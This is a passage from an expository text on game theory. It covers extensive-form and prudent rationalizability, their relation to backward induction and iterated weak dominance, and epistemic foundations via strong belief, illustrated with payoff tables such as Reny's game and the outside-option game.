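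De Vito removes this difficulty by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. A player can then regard something as possible yet infinitely less likely than something else. Players cautiously believe a hypothesis if they consider each combination of opponents' strategies that fits it infinitely more likely than all the combinations that do not fit it put together. They c-strongly believe it if they cautiously believe it at the start and at every later information set that does not contradict it.

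In this version, a strategy survives round *n* if it is a best reply to beliefs under which the player c-strongly believes that the opponents' strategies survived each earlier round. Each round adds a requirement, so the set of allowed beliefs shrinks.

In the outside-option game, Bob may enter round two thinking that Ann will almost certainly stay out. Let ε be a positive infinitesimal, and suppose that he gives In-U probability ε, In-D probability ε², and Out the rest. Round one removed In-D, and both of the surviving strategies are infinitely more likely than In-D, as the definition requires. When Ann goes in, Bob applies Bayes' rule. In-U now has probability

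ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε),

which is infinitely close to 1, so he chooses L. He never has to replace a contradicted belief with a new one, because he had given her entry a positive probability. The forward-induction conclusion is already contained in how much smaller ε² is than ε.

De Vito proves that this version agrees after every round with both iterated weak dominance and the original definition of prudent rationalizability. The main step uses the fact that a strategy that has survived *n* rounds of weak dominance is, for each of those rounds, a best reply to an ordinary belief that gives positive probability to everything the opponents could still do in that round. De Vito adds up these beliefs with weights 1, ε, ε² and so on, from the latest round to the earliest, and rescales the sum. The strategy is a best reply to each belief and therefore to the combined belief, and the weights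 put the opponents' strategies in the required order of likelihood.

### Caution against explanation

In a game where everyone moves once and simultaneously, requiring caution can only remove strategies, because a best reply to a belief that rules nothing out is still a best reply to a belief. In a game with sequential moves, caution can also change how players explain a surprising move. Heifetz and his co-authors found a game in which none of one player's prudent strategies are extensive-form rationalizable.

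A change to the guessing game between Cora and Dan shows how this can happen. Cora again stops or secretly writes X or Y, and Dan, if she writes, gets 1 for guessing the letter and 0 for a wrong guess. Now he can also tear up the paper unread, which costs him 1. If Cora stops, he gets 0. Her payoffs are:

| | Dan guesses X | Dan guesses Y | Dan tears it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
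| **Write X** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Write Y** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the extensive form, round one removes only Dan's option of tearing up the paper. Writing X survives because it is as good for Cora as stopping if she is certain that Dan will guess X. Writing Y survives because it would give her a payoff of 3 if Dan tore up the paper. Round two removes writing Y, since Dan will not tear up the paper. In round three, Dan must conclude that any paper he sees says X, so he guesses X.

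With weak dominance, round one also removes writing X, which never gives a higher payoff than stopping and sometimes gives a lower one. Round two removes writing Y, as before, but in that same round Y is the only explanation Dan has left for a paper, so he guesses Y. Under extensive-form rationalizability, he makes the opposite guess.

Dan can explain the paper in two ways. Perhaps Cora understands that he would never tear it up but is careless, and wrote X because she felt sure of his guess. Or perhaps she is careful but has not thought about his incentives, and wrote Y hoping he would tear it up. Extensive-form rationalizability selects the careless Cora because she has reasoned further, while prudent rationalizability selects the careful one. De Vito describes prudent rationalizability as giving caution priority, because players keep treating an opponent as cautious even after a move that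 no prudent strategy allows.

It's not obvious which priority is right. Surely many people rule out possibilities, and many haven't thought through somebody else's incentives. Dan's most sensible reaction might be to remain unsure which kind of person he is facing, but neither procedure leaves him unsure.

In this example caution at least adds no path, since it predicts that Cora stops, which extensive-form rationalizability also allows. Heifetz and colleagues announced a proof that this always holds in the abstract of an early version of their paper, but by 2021 they stated it only as a conjecture. Catonini (2024), in *Iterated Admissibility does not Refine Extensive-form Rationalizability*, showed that it is false, because in some games outcomes that are not extensive-form rationalizable survive iterated weak dominance. As Schipper points out, this also settles the conjecture about prudent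 rationalizability, which is equivalent to iterated weak dominance. Anyone who uses weak dominance as a shortcut in a game with ties may therefore predict an outcome that the tree procedure excludes.

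## Comparison with backward induction

Backward induction solves a game of perfect information from its last moves to its first. At each final decision point, it selects the action that gives the player moving there the highest payoff. With those choices fixed, each action at the points just before leads to one known ending, so the best action there is found the same way, and the process repeats back to the root. If the game has no relevant ties, this gives exactly one action at every decision point, including points that play never reaches, and so exactly one path.

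Players who reason by backward induction take past moves as given and consider only what the others will do next. Extensive-form rationalizability also requires them to consider why an opponent made the earlier moves. The two kinds of reasoning can lead to opposite actions at the same point of a game, but in games of perfect information without relevant ties they always lead to the same path of play.

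Battigalli proved in 1997 that in finite games without chance moves, every combination of extensive-form rationalizable strategies leads to the end point that backward induction selects. In these games, every combination of strategies that survives iterated weak dominance also leads to that end point. Guarino's variant of extensive-form rationalizability, which uses only rankings of the outcomes, selects the same end point.

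The theorem saves a lot of work. In the game with 20 opening moves and a yes-or-no answer, it replaces a huge table with 21 decisions, one for the opening move and one for the answer to each possible opening move.

### Reny's game

The theorem covers the path but not the replies to moves off the path. In Reny's four-move game, the two methods give player 2 different plans:

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
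|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at move 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at move 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 stops at move 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at move 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 0 |

Under backward induction, player 2 stops at move 4, so player 1 stops at move 3, so player 2 stops at move 2, and so player 1 stops at move 1. Player 1 also stops at move 1 under extensive-form rationalizability, but if player 1 continued, player 2 would continue at move 2 and then stop at move 4.

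The difference comes from what player 2 believes at move 2 about player 1's next move. If *r* is the probability that player 1 will continue at move 3, player 2 expects a payoff of 2*r* from waiting until move 4 and gets 1 from stopping, so waiting is better when *r* is above one half. Player 2's *r* is 0 under backward induction and 1 under extensive-form rationalizability.

Under both beliefs, player 2 thinks player 1 has made an error. If *r* is 0, player 2 thinks player 1 gave up a sure 2 by a slip, will make no further slips, and will now settle for 1. If *r* is 1, player 2 thinks player 1 acted on purpose in the hope of getting 3, which requires player 2 to give up a payoff of 2 at move 4. Player 1 is then acting sensibly on a wrong opinion of player 2. In either case player 1 stops at move 1, because continuing would yield 0 if player 2 stopped at move 2 and at most 1 if player 2 waited.

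In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) compare this game with one that swaps player 1's payoffs from stopping at moves 1 and 3, so that player 1 gets 1 by stopping at move 1 and 2 by stopping at move 3. Player 1 can then reasonably continue at move 1 in order to stop at move 3. Player 2 no longer has to conclude that player 1 is aiming for the payoff of 3, and player 2 stops at move 2 under both methods.

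### Why the paths agree

In a game with no relevant ties, extensive-form rationalizability leaves only one path. If the strategies that survive a round still lead to several end points, there is a decision point from which more than one of these can be reached, but where each action leads to only one. The player who moves there gets a different payoff at each of them. A strategy that leads to a worse one is not a best reply at that point under any belief about the surviving strategies, so the next round removes it. The rounds continue until only one end point is left.

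It is harder to show that this end point is the backward-induction one, because an early round may remove a strategy that backward induction prescribes. In Reny's game, for example, round two removes player 2's plan to stop at move 2.

Battigalli, following Reny, solved this problem with a tool from equilibrium theory, the fully stable sets of Kohlberg and Mertens. Roughly, a set of Nash equilibria is fully stable if every slightly perturbed version of the game has an equilibrium close to the set. The proof has three steps:

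1. Every game has a fully stable set that lies within one connected group of equilibria, meaning that one can pass gradually from any member of the group to any other. In a game of perfect information without relevant ties, all the equilibria in such a group lead to the same end point.
2. Every fully stable set contains an equilibrium that produces the same play as some subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies that forms an equilibrium in every subgame. Backward induction gives the only subgame-perfect equilibrium here, so the end point in step 1 is the backward-induction one.
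3. If one deletes weakly dominated strategies, the fully stable set still contains a fully stable set of the smaller game. Each round of extensive-form rationalizability deletes only weakly dominated strategies, so the backward-induction end point is still there after the last round, when only one end point remains.

Battigalli remarked in a footnote that he knew of no more intuitive proof. Several have appeared since.

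Chen and Micali derive the theorem from order independence, which means that all orders of removing conditionally dominated strategies lead to the same paths. When backward induction rules out an action at a decision point, every strategy that reaches the point and takes that action is conditionally dominated there by one that takes the better action, so it can be deleted. Backward induction is therefore one such order, though often a slow one. In Reny's game, it deletes player 2's plan never to stop, then player 1's plan never to stop, then player 2's plan to wait until move 4, and finally player 1's plan to continue and stop at move 3. This order deletes the plan that extensive-form rationalizability keeps for player 2, but both end with player 1 stopping at once.

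Perea's proof in *Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome* also treats backward induction as one possible order of elimination, but it uses beliefs instead of dominance. It relies on a property that Catonini (2018) explains in *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*. If players strongly believe that their opponents use strategies from a smaller set, they can justify fewer kinds of behaviour along the paths that this set allows. Away from those paths, the smaller set may justify behaviour that the larger one ruled out. This is why the order of elimination can change player 2's reply in Reny's game but not the path of play.

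Heifetz and Perea (2015), in *On the Outcome Equivalence of Backward Induction and Extensive Form Rationalizability*, gave a direct proof of outcome equivalence that does not require the strategies to agree. Catonini's proof also contains an argument that requires no knowledge of equilibrium theory. For games of perfect information without relevant ties, it goes roughly as follows.

Assume the theorem holds for all smaller games, and suppose some round removes the backward-induction path. Then some player prefers to leave the path, whatever surviving replies that player expects. The path had survived until then, so the opponents could have been certain that the player would follow it. Because the departure surprises them, they can form new beliefs about how the player will continue and choose any best reply to such a belief. The player can likewise continue with any best reply to a belief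 about the opponents' replies, since leaving is attractive under all of those beliefs.

The rounds therefore remove no more in the part of the tree after the departure than they would if that part were a game of its own. By assumption, that smaller game ends at its own backward-induction end point, so the player can expect to reach it after leaving the path. That end point gives the player a lower payoff than staying does, which is why backward induction keeps the player on the path. This contradicts the supposition that leaving is better whatever replies the player expects.

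Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) showed that a path is consistent with common strong belief in utility maximization exactly when it is the backward-induction path. In *The Logic of Backward Induction* (2013), Arieli and Aumann replaced utility maximization with a rationality condition they consider more compelling and derived the same path with a simpler proof.

### Prior agreements and ties

The theorem assumes that players begin without any further shared expectations. Catonini points out that restrictions on their beliefs can lead to a completely different path, even in games without relevant ties. He proves, however, that belief in one particular path never adds a path to those that extensive-form rationalizability allows, so it leaves either the backward-induction path or no strategies at all.

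Suppose, for example, that Ann and Bob agree never to stop in the four-move centipede game, and each initially believes that the other will keep the agreement. Bob still prefers to stop at move 4, which gives him 5 instead of 4. In round two, Ann must believe both that he is rational and that he will never stop. No belief satisfies both conditions, so no strategies survive the procedure.

With relevant ties, backward induction may allow several paths. Suppose that in Reny's game player 2 gets 2 instead of 0 when nobody stops. Player 2 is then indifferent at move 4. Player 1 should stop at move 3 if player 2 will stop at move 4, and continue otherwise. Both actions are therefore reasonable at every decision point, and if players may have different expectations about how player 2 will break the tie, all five endings are possible.

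Extensive-form rationalizability allows only three outcomes: play ends at move 1, play ends at move 4, or nobody stops. As in the original game, it removes player 1's plan to continue and then stop at move 3, so player 2 does not stop at move 2. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar example by Chen and Micali and note that the extensive-form rationalizable paths are always among the backward-induction paths, even with ties. Chen and Micali add that when ties produce several subgame-perfect equilibria, some strategies in these equilibria may not survive any order of elimination.

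### Backward reasoning with simultaneous moves

Plain backward induction does not work when players move simultaneously, because a player's best action then depends on a choice the player cannot see. Perea's *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* instead uses common belief in future rationality. At every information set, players believe that their opponents will choose optimally now and at all later information sets, that their opponents believe the same about their own opponents, and so on. The concept does not restrict what players believe about past choices.

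Penta developed a closely related concept, backwards rationalizability. Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, define it in rounds. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal at every point of the game under some conditional belief system in which the player expects, at each point, that the opponents will continue as some of their surviving strategies would. Those strategies need not reach that point, so a player can think that an opponent got there by mistake and will play sensibly from then on.

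Perea's backward procedure is the algorithm for common belief in future rationality. It differs from the conditional dominance procedure only in that a strategy dominated at one information set stays on the lists of remaining strategies at later ones.

Catonini and Penta discuss a game of Perea's that shows what this changes. Player 1 can stay out and get 4. If player 1 goes in, the two players choose simultaneously, with these payoffs (the names of the actions are new here):

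| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 3 | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 6, 0 |

Right always gives player 2 less than Left, so both procedures delete it. Once Right is deleted, Bottom always gives player 1 less than Top, so both procedures delete Bottom too. Going in and choosing Middle gives player 1 at most 3, which is less than 4, so both procedures delete this plan at the start of the game.

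The backward algorithm keeps Middle among the moves player 2 thinks player 1 might make, because player 1 has already decided to go in when player 2 chooses. After entry, Top and Middle remain for player 1, and Left and Centre for player 2, and each of the four is a best reply to one of the others. Player 1 may therefore stay out, or go in and choose Top in the hope of getting 5.

Extensive-form rationalizability deletes Middle from player 2's list as well. Player 2 then expects Top or Bottom, and Left is better against both. In round three, player 1 expects a payoff of only 2 from going in and choosing Top, so player 1 stays out.

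The game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium also has player 1 staying out. If player 1 entered, the players would randomize, with Top and Middle equally likely and Left three times as likely as Centre, giving player 1 an average of 2.75. This equilibrium requires the players to expect these probabilities, while backwards rationalizability does not require their expectations to agree. With perfect information and no relevant ties, the two concepts coincide.

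Backward reasoning sometimes rules out more replies than extensive-form rationalizability does. In Perea's earlier game, where backward reasoning selects e for player 2 and extensive-form rationalizability selects f, suppose that player 1 gets 5 instead of 3 from ending the game at once. Starting with a is then irrational, because it gives player 1 at most 4. Player 2 therefore cannot explain a as a rational choice, so extensive-form rationalizability keeps both e and f, while backward reasoning still selects e.

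### What looking only forward gains and costs

Backwards rationalizability does not depend on the order of elimination. As with strict dominance in a normal-form game, a strategy that could have been deleted at one step can still be deleted later. Catonini and Penta also prove that the concept makes the same predictions for the remainder of a game as it would if that remainder were a separate game. One can therefore solve a game in stages by applying normal-form rationalizability to the last simultaneous choices, then to the part of the game that begins one step earlier, and so on.

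Extensive-form rationalizability does not have this property. If we cut the first move from Reny's game, player 2 moves first, and extensive-form rationalizability requires player 2 to stop at once. If we put the first move back, it requires player 2 to wait. The payoffs still within reach are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that in the full game player 1 has already turned down a payoff of 2.

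Like other concepts that look only towards the future, common belief in future rationality depends on the order of moves, even when nobody sees the other's move. Perea shows this with an example that has the following structure, with payoffs chosen here:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

C is always the worst choice for player 1, and Y is a good choice for player 2 only against C. The strategies that common belief in future rationality allows depend on the order of moves:

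| Order of moves | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 first | A, B | X, Y |
| Player 2 first | A, B | X |
| Both at once | A | X |

If player 1 moves first, player 1 has already chosen when player 2 decides, so player 2 may believe that the choice was C and reply with Y. If player 2 moves first, player 2 must expect a sensible choice from player 1 and so chooses X, but player 1 may then believe that player 2 chose Y. If they move at the same time, neither can hold such a belief. Extensive-form rationalizability gives A and X in all three cases.

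It seems odd that the order matters here, since neither player learns anything between the two moves. Catonini and Penta avoid the problem by studying games in which players see all past moves. Players who cannot see each other's choices then count as moving at the same time.

### Perea's conjecture

Extensive-form rationalizability and common belief in future rationality can allow completely different replies, but in all of Perea's 2010 examples, every path allowed by the first was also allowed by the second. He conjectured that this is always true and left it as an open problem.

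Catonini proved the conjecture in 2018 for games in which players see all past moves, using backwards rationalizability. His proof first shows that, in terms of paths, backwards rationalizability is an incomplete order of elimination for extensive-form rationalizability. Further rounds of elimination may remove paths but cannot add any. Since every complete order leads to the same paths, every extensive-form rationalizable path is also backwards rationalizable. Battigalli's theorem follows because a game with perfect information and no relevant ties has only one backward-induction path.

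Meier and Perea (2024), in *Forward Induction in a Backward Inductive Manner*, extended the result to games with imperfect information. Their proof uses a new concept that combines forward and backward induction reasoning.

### Combining the two directions

Meier and Perea call their concept forward and backward rationalizability. It first applies extensive-form rationalizability to the last period of the game. It then applies it to the last two periods together, keeping the restrictions from the first step, and continues in this way until it covers the whole game.

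In Reny's game, the step for move 4 has player 2 stop there, the step from move 3 onwards has player 1 stop at move 3, and the step from move 2 onwards has player 2 stop at move 2. The last step, which adds player 1's opening move, cannot bring back player 2's plan to wait. In the battle of the sexes with an outside option, the first step removes nothing, because after Ann enters, each venue is a best reply to the other player choosing the same venue, so forward induction then works as usual.

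The three concepts leave these strategies, with player 1's or Ann's first:

| Game | Common belief in future rationality | Extensive-form rationalizability | Forward and backward rationalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reny's game | Stop at move 1; stop at move 2 | Stop at move 1; wait until move 4 | Stop at move 1; stop at move 2 |
| Outside option | Out and In-U; L and R | In-U; L | In-U; L |
| Perea's game | b; e | b; f | b; e |
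| Entry with three actions each | Out and In-Top; Left and Centre | Out; Left | Out; Left |

Meier and Perea prove that their combined concept always leads to the same paths as extensive-form rationalizability, and that its strategies are always backwards rationalizable. Together, these results establish Perea's conjecture that backwards rationalizable strategies can produce every extensive-form rationalizable path.

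They also argue that the combined concept better describes reactions to surprises, and the shortened version of Reny's game illustrates one of their reasons. Suppose that player 2 at first knows only the part of the game from move 2 onwards and plans to stop. Player 2 then learns that player 1 had an earlier chance to take 2 and passed it up. Under extensive-form rationalizability, this news reverses the plan. Under forward and backward rationalizability, learning about earlier moves can narrow down what a player might do but never leads the player to adopt a plan already ruled out, so player 2 still stops.

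## What the concept assumes about surprised players, and objections to it

In Reny's game, player 2 waits at move 2 because he infers that player 1, having turned down a payoff of 2, must be hoping for 3, even if that hope is misguided. Extensive-form rationalizability requires players to look for a purpose behind every surprising move, even if the best one they can find is foolish. Most of the dispute about the concept is over whether this requirement is reasonable, or even consistent.

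### Degrees of rationality

Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Rationality Orderings and the Best Rationalization Principle*, begins with a simpler idea, the rationalization principle, which says that players should try to interpret what they see on the assumption that their opponents are not using irrational strategies. If only strategies that are never a best reply count as irrational, the principle takes the elimination no further than round two. If every strategy removed in some round counts as irrational, the principle cannot support the solution of the burning-money game, in which player 1 keeps the unit and chooses U. Burning the unit is then irrational whether player 1 goes on to choose U or D, but the argument for the solution requires player 2 to be sure, after seeing player 1 burn the unit, that player 1 will choose U.

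Battigalli's answer is that irrationality comes in degrees. Strategies that fall in round one have degree 0, those that fall in round two have degree 1, and so on, and the strategies that survive every round have the highest degree. In the burning-money game the ranking is:

| Degree | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burn, D | |
| 1 | | LR, RR |
| 2 | Keep, D | |
| 3 | | RL |
| 4 | Burn, U | |
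| 5 | Keep, U | LL |

"Burn, U" has degree 4 because it makes sense for a player 1 who expects L after burning and R otherwise. No belief justifies "Burn, D". A player 2 who sees player 1 burn the unit should therefore expect U, even though neither strategy is fully rational.

Under the best-rationalization principle, players should always believe that their opponents are using the most rational strategies consistent with what they have seen, or the least irrational ones if no rational strategy fits. If a player learned only that an opponent had used one of two strategies with different degrees of rationality, the player would give the less rational one probability zero, whatever other reasons there were to expect it.

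The degrees depend on what players may believe, and their beliefs depend on the degrees, but Battigalli proves that exactly one ranking is consistent with itself, and that the rounds of Pearce's procedure produce it if beliefs may be correlated. The principle can also lead to solutions other than extensive-form rationalizability, depending on how belief and best reply are defined. For example, if players have a ranked list of beliefs and use the lower ones to break ties left by the higher ones, it leads to iterated weak dominance.

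### Strong belief and the theorem of 2002

A ranking of strategies does not explicitly describe what players think of one another's reasoning. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi 2001, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2002) supplies that description, and its central notion is strong belief. A player strongly believes a hypothesis if the player is certain of it at the start of the game and at every later information set that does not contradict it. The player therefore gives it up only when the evidence refutes it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker arrived at much the same notion independently.

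Whether a player is rational depends partly on what that player believes. In the outside-option game, Out is rational for Ann if she expects R and irrational if she expects L, so Bob cannot judge her rationality without a view of what she expects. R is rational for Bob only if he would think D likely after Ann goes in, so her judgment of his rationality depends on what she thinks he would believe then. Continuing in this way gives an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. At every information set, it contains a player's beliefs about the opponents' strategies, about their beliefs, about their beliefs about beliefs, and so on.

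Game theorists describe such hierarchies with types. A type is a label for a player's entire state of mind, and it comes with a conditional belief system about the opponents' strategies and types. Because the opponents' types have beliefs of their own, a single type describes a whole hierarchy. A type structure lists the types each player might have. It is complete if every conditional belief system about the opponents' strategies and types belongs to some type. Battigalli and Siniscalchi had shown in earlier work that every finite game has a complete type structure.

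Their theorem matches the rounds of the procedure to assumptions about the players. Each row of the following table adds an assumption to the rows above it, and the last column gives the effect in the outside-option game:

| Round | Assumption about each player | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is rational | In-D |
| 2 | Strongly believes that the opponent is rational | R |
| 3 | Strongly believes that the opponent meets the assumptions for rounds 1 and 2 | Out |
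| *n* | Strongly believes that the opponent meets the assumptions for rounds 1 to *n* − 1 | Nothing from round 4 on |

In any complete type structure, the strategies that survive round *n* are exactly those that a player could use if they are rational and hold *n* − 1 orders of strong belief in rationality. A player who is rational and holds every order of strong belief satisfies "rationality and common strong belief in rationality", and the strategies such a player could use are exactly the extensive-form rationalizable ones.

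The wording of the third assumption matters because a strong belief that the opponent is rational can conflict with a separate strong belief that the opponent strongly believes in the player's own rationality. This happens in Reny's game. When player 1 continues at move 1, player 2 can still think that player 1 is rational and mistakenly hopes for a payoff of 3, or that player 1 believes in player 2's rationality but is irrational. The move rules out neither player 1's rationality nor player 1's belief in player 2's rationality, so the two separate strong beliefs would require player 2 to be certain of both. But a rational player 1 who believed that player 2 was rational would have stopped, because a rational player 2 never allows the payoff of 3.

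Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid the contradiction by assuming that player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational, and also strongly believes the joint hypothesis that player 1 is rational and believed in player 2's rationality. Player 1's move refutes the joint hypothesis, so player 2 drops the hypothesis that player 1 believed in player 2's rationality and keeps the hypothesis that player 1 is rational. Keeping the first and dropping the second would give a different theory.

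Extensive-form rationalizability also depends on players distinguishing degrees of sophistication. Stalnaker sketched a theory in which surprised players keep only the belief that their opponents are rational. This theory leads to two rounds of weak dominance followed by repeated strict dominance. It gives the same answer as extensive-form rationalizability in the outside-option game, but it does not rule out burning in the burning-money game. Suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 will burn the unit and then sees player 1 keep it. "Keep, D" is rational for a player 1 who expects R, so player 2 may reply with R. Player 2 has to expect U only if she also believes player 1 knows that burning guarantees him a payoff of 2.

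Battigalli and Siniscalchi say that their theorem lets potential users judge whether the concept's assumptions are plausible in a given situation. They do not present it as an unqualified argument for the concept.

### Why an extra assumption can admit new behaviour

The theorem needs a complete type structure because strong belief is not monotonic. Play can contradict a narrow hypothesis but remain consistent with a broader one, which would still restrict the player's beliefs. Stronger assumptions about the players can therefore leave a surprised player's beliefs less restricted.

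Brandenburger and colleagues work this out for the outside-option game. Suppose everyone takes it as understood that Bob is tough and always goes for his best outcome, which is 4 from D and R. More precisely,

- Ann is certain, at the start and after going in, that Bob will choose R;
- Bob is certain, at the start and after Ann goes in, that she believes this;
- Ann is certain that Bob believes that, and so on without end.

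The players' beliefs are otherwise unrestricted. In particular, Bob may in fact be willing to choose L.

If Ann expects Bob to choose R, she can get at most 2 by going in, so if she is rational she stays out. Bob initially believes that she is rational and will stay out. If she goes in, he can't explain it as the choice of a rational player who expects R, so strong belief in her rationality no longer restricts what he thinks. He may decide that she has chosen In-D, to which R is his best reply. All further assumptions about strong belief also hold, so Ann stays out and Bob may plan either L or R.

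In a complete type structure, some types of Ann expect L, and for them In-U is rational. Bob can therefore explain her entry as rational, and he must adopt that explanation. The understanding that he is tough removes those types, so he no longer has that explanation. Adding this assumption changes the prediction from Ann going in and getting 4 to Ann staying out and getting 3.

The argument depends heavily on the second assumption in the list. After Ann enters, most people in Bob's position would wonder whether she hadn't heard of his reputation, or had heard of it and doubted it. The assumption rules out both explanations, so Bob must sooner believe that she is irrational than that she does not expect R.

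That seems right in some situations. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2009), in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, give the example of driving. If everyone takes it for granted that people drive on the right and dislike accidents, then Ann can't explain a car on the left by supposing that its driver expects her to be on the left too. Their version of the outside-option game uses a social convention instead of a reputation.

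### Predictions for every possible context

An outside observer usually doesn't know what the players take for granted. Battigalli and Friedenberg therefore asked which strategies are consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality in at least one type structure. Their answer uses only the game itself. In a two-player game, a set of strategies for Ann together with a set for Bob is an extensive-form best response set if each strategy *s* in Ann's set has a conditional belief system such that

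- *s* is a best reply to it at every information set that *s* reaches,
- Ann strongly believes that Bob's strategy is in his set, and
- every other strategy that is a best reply to the same beliefs is also in Ann's set,

and the same holds with the players exchanged. Every type structure leads to such a set, though the set may be empty, and every such set comes from some type structure.

The outside-option game has three non-empty extensive-form best response sets. One contains In-U and L, the extensive-form rationalizable strategies. Another contains Out with both L and R, as in the story about Bob's toughness, and the third contains Out and R. They can't be merged, because if Ann's set contained both Out and In-U, Bob would have to expect In-U after her entry, which would rule out R.

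The last of the three conditions is easy to overlook. In an example by Battigalli and Friedenberg, Ann can stay out and get 2, or go in, after which she and Bob choose simultaneously (the row and column names are added here):

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Right is never a best reply for Bob. If Ann believes that he is rational, staying out is optimal only if she thinks Left and Centre equally likely, because otherwise going in gives her more than the 2 she gets by staying out. Without the third condition, a set with Out for Ann and Left and Centre for Bob would qualify, since Bob could choose Left if he expected Bottom after her entry. But if Ann thinks Left and Centre equally likely, going in and choosing Top or Middle is as good for her as staying out, so the third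 condition requires her set to include both. Bob then has a rational explanation for her entry, must expect Top or Middle, and chooses Centre. Ann foresees this, so she goes in and chooses Middle, which makes Out impossible in every context.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's directed rationalizability instead builds the context into the rounds. It runs the usual procedure but admits only beliefs from a list fixed in advance. In the tough Bob case, Ann's list contains only certainty of R. Round one removes both of her plans to go in, and later rounds remove nothing. In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) point out that the two concepts are equivalent, since every extensive-form best response set results from directed rationalizability for some list of beliefs, and every list leads to such a set.

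This is surprising, because the lists restrict only players' beliefs about strategies, while a context may also restrict their beliefs about beliefs. The proof constructs the list from the final set of strategies. Taking the beliefs about strategies that the context allows instead can give the wrong list.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi also use strong belief to analyse expectations that come from an equilibrium. In a signalling game, a sender with private information sends a message and a receiver responds. Suppose both expect a certain outcome, but the sender sends an unexpected message. The receiver still believes that the sender is rational, expected that outcome and thought the receiver rational, so the receiver rules out every kind of sender who could only lose by sending the message. An outcome is consistent with this reasoning exactly when it passes Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion.

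### Which belief gives way

When Ann goes in against a tough Bob, he can't keep believing both that she is rational and that she expects R. Directed rationalizability has him drop the belief that she is rational. Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, argues that this is sometimes the wrong choice and illustrates the point with a bribery game. Ann can offer a bribe to Bob, a public official, or do nothing, which gives both of them 0. If he reports her, she gets −2 and he gets 0. If he accepts, she can carry out her plan, which gives each of them 1, or repent and go to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and Bob −3.

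Without restrictions on beliefs, extensive-form rationalizability removes Ann's plan to bribe and repent, then Bob's plan to report, and then Ann's decision not to bribe. Now suppose Ann starts out certain that Bob would report her.

If Ann's certainty comes from a convention that everyone regards as binding in such situations, Bob has no rational explanation for a bribe. He may fear that Ann will repent and therefore report her. Under directed rationalizability, which describes this case, Ann offers no bribe.

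If Bob has merely announced that he would report a bribe and Ann offers one anyway, he has a better explanation, which is that she did not take his words seriously. He then expects her to carry out her plan, and accepts. Ann can work this out, so she can't go on believing the announcement. Catonini's selective rationalizability, which describes this second case, runs extensive-form rationalizability to the end before adding the extra beliefs. A surprised player keeps every order of belief in rationality that fits the observed move and drops any extra beliefs that conflict with it. In the bribery game no strategy survives, which means that Ann can't combine the announced belief with this reasoning. Selective rationalizability does not determine what the players would do instead.

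The same happens in the outside-option game if Bob has only declared his toughness, because extensive-form rationalizability leaves only L for him. If the two players only choose a venue, with no outside option, an agreement to meet at B does not conflict with extensive-form rationalizability and selects that venue.

By construction, selective rationalizability never allows a strategy that extensive-form rationalizability excludes. But its prediction is not always narrower than that of directed rationalizability with the same extra beliefs. In some of Catonini's examples the two give entirely different predictions, and in others directed rationalizability rules out every strategy while selective rationalizability does not. They predict the same paths of play if the extra beliefs amount to expecting one particular path. Catonini thinks that after a non-binding agreement, people are more likely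 to doubt that a deviator believed in the agreement than that the deviator is rational. That seems right for promises and threats. For long-standing customs the opposite is at least as plausible, and the game tree and payoffs don't determine which case applies.

### Can rationality be common belief at an irrational information set?

All these versions assume that players can sensibly hold beliefs about rationality at points that rational players would never reach. Several critics disagreed. In his 1997 paper, Battigalli cites Reny and Basu for the objection that extensive-form rationalizability deals badly with counterfactuals, which here are situations that the theory rules out. He cites Reny and Binmore for the stronger claim that the theory contradicts itself.

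The first example in that paper has the structure of the guessing game, in which Cora stops for a payoff of 2 because she expects Dan to guess X. If common knowledge of rationality leads Cora to stop, Dan can never see a written letter. Yet this result depends on Dan inferring, if he did see one, that Cora is rational enough not to have written Y. It is unclear why he should trust her rationality at a point that common knowledge of rationality excludes.

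The critics add that Cora might exploit this. If Dan takes a written letter as evidence that she is irrational, she could write X and collect 3 when he guesses Y.

Battigalli replies that the theory requires less than common knowledge of rationality in one respect, because the players' shared belief in the theory has to hold only at the beginning of the game. Once Dan sees a letter, he falls back on the weaker hypothesis that Cora does not use strictly dominated strategies, and her move is consistent with that. In another respect the theory requires more, because the players must also share a hierarchy of fallback hypotheses, and Cora has to know at the start which one Dan would adopt.

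This disposes of the charge of contradiction. A result by Battigalli and Siniscalchi supports the reply. At any point that extensive-form rationalizable strategies can reach, it is possible for rationality and common certainty of rationality to hold. Conflict can therefore arise only where the theory predicts that play will not go. (Reny has an example that shows the converse is false. Common certainty of rationality is sometimes possible even at a point that extensive-form rationalizability excludes.)

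The reply is a much weaker answer to the objection about manipulation. Battigalli concedes that his theory, like most theories of extensive games, ignores such problems "or, at best, 'sterilizes' them". Cora can't hope to mislead Dan because the theory assumes that she knows how he would react.

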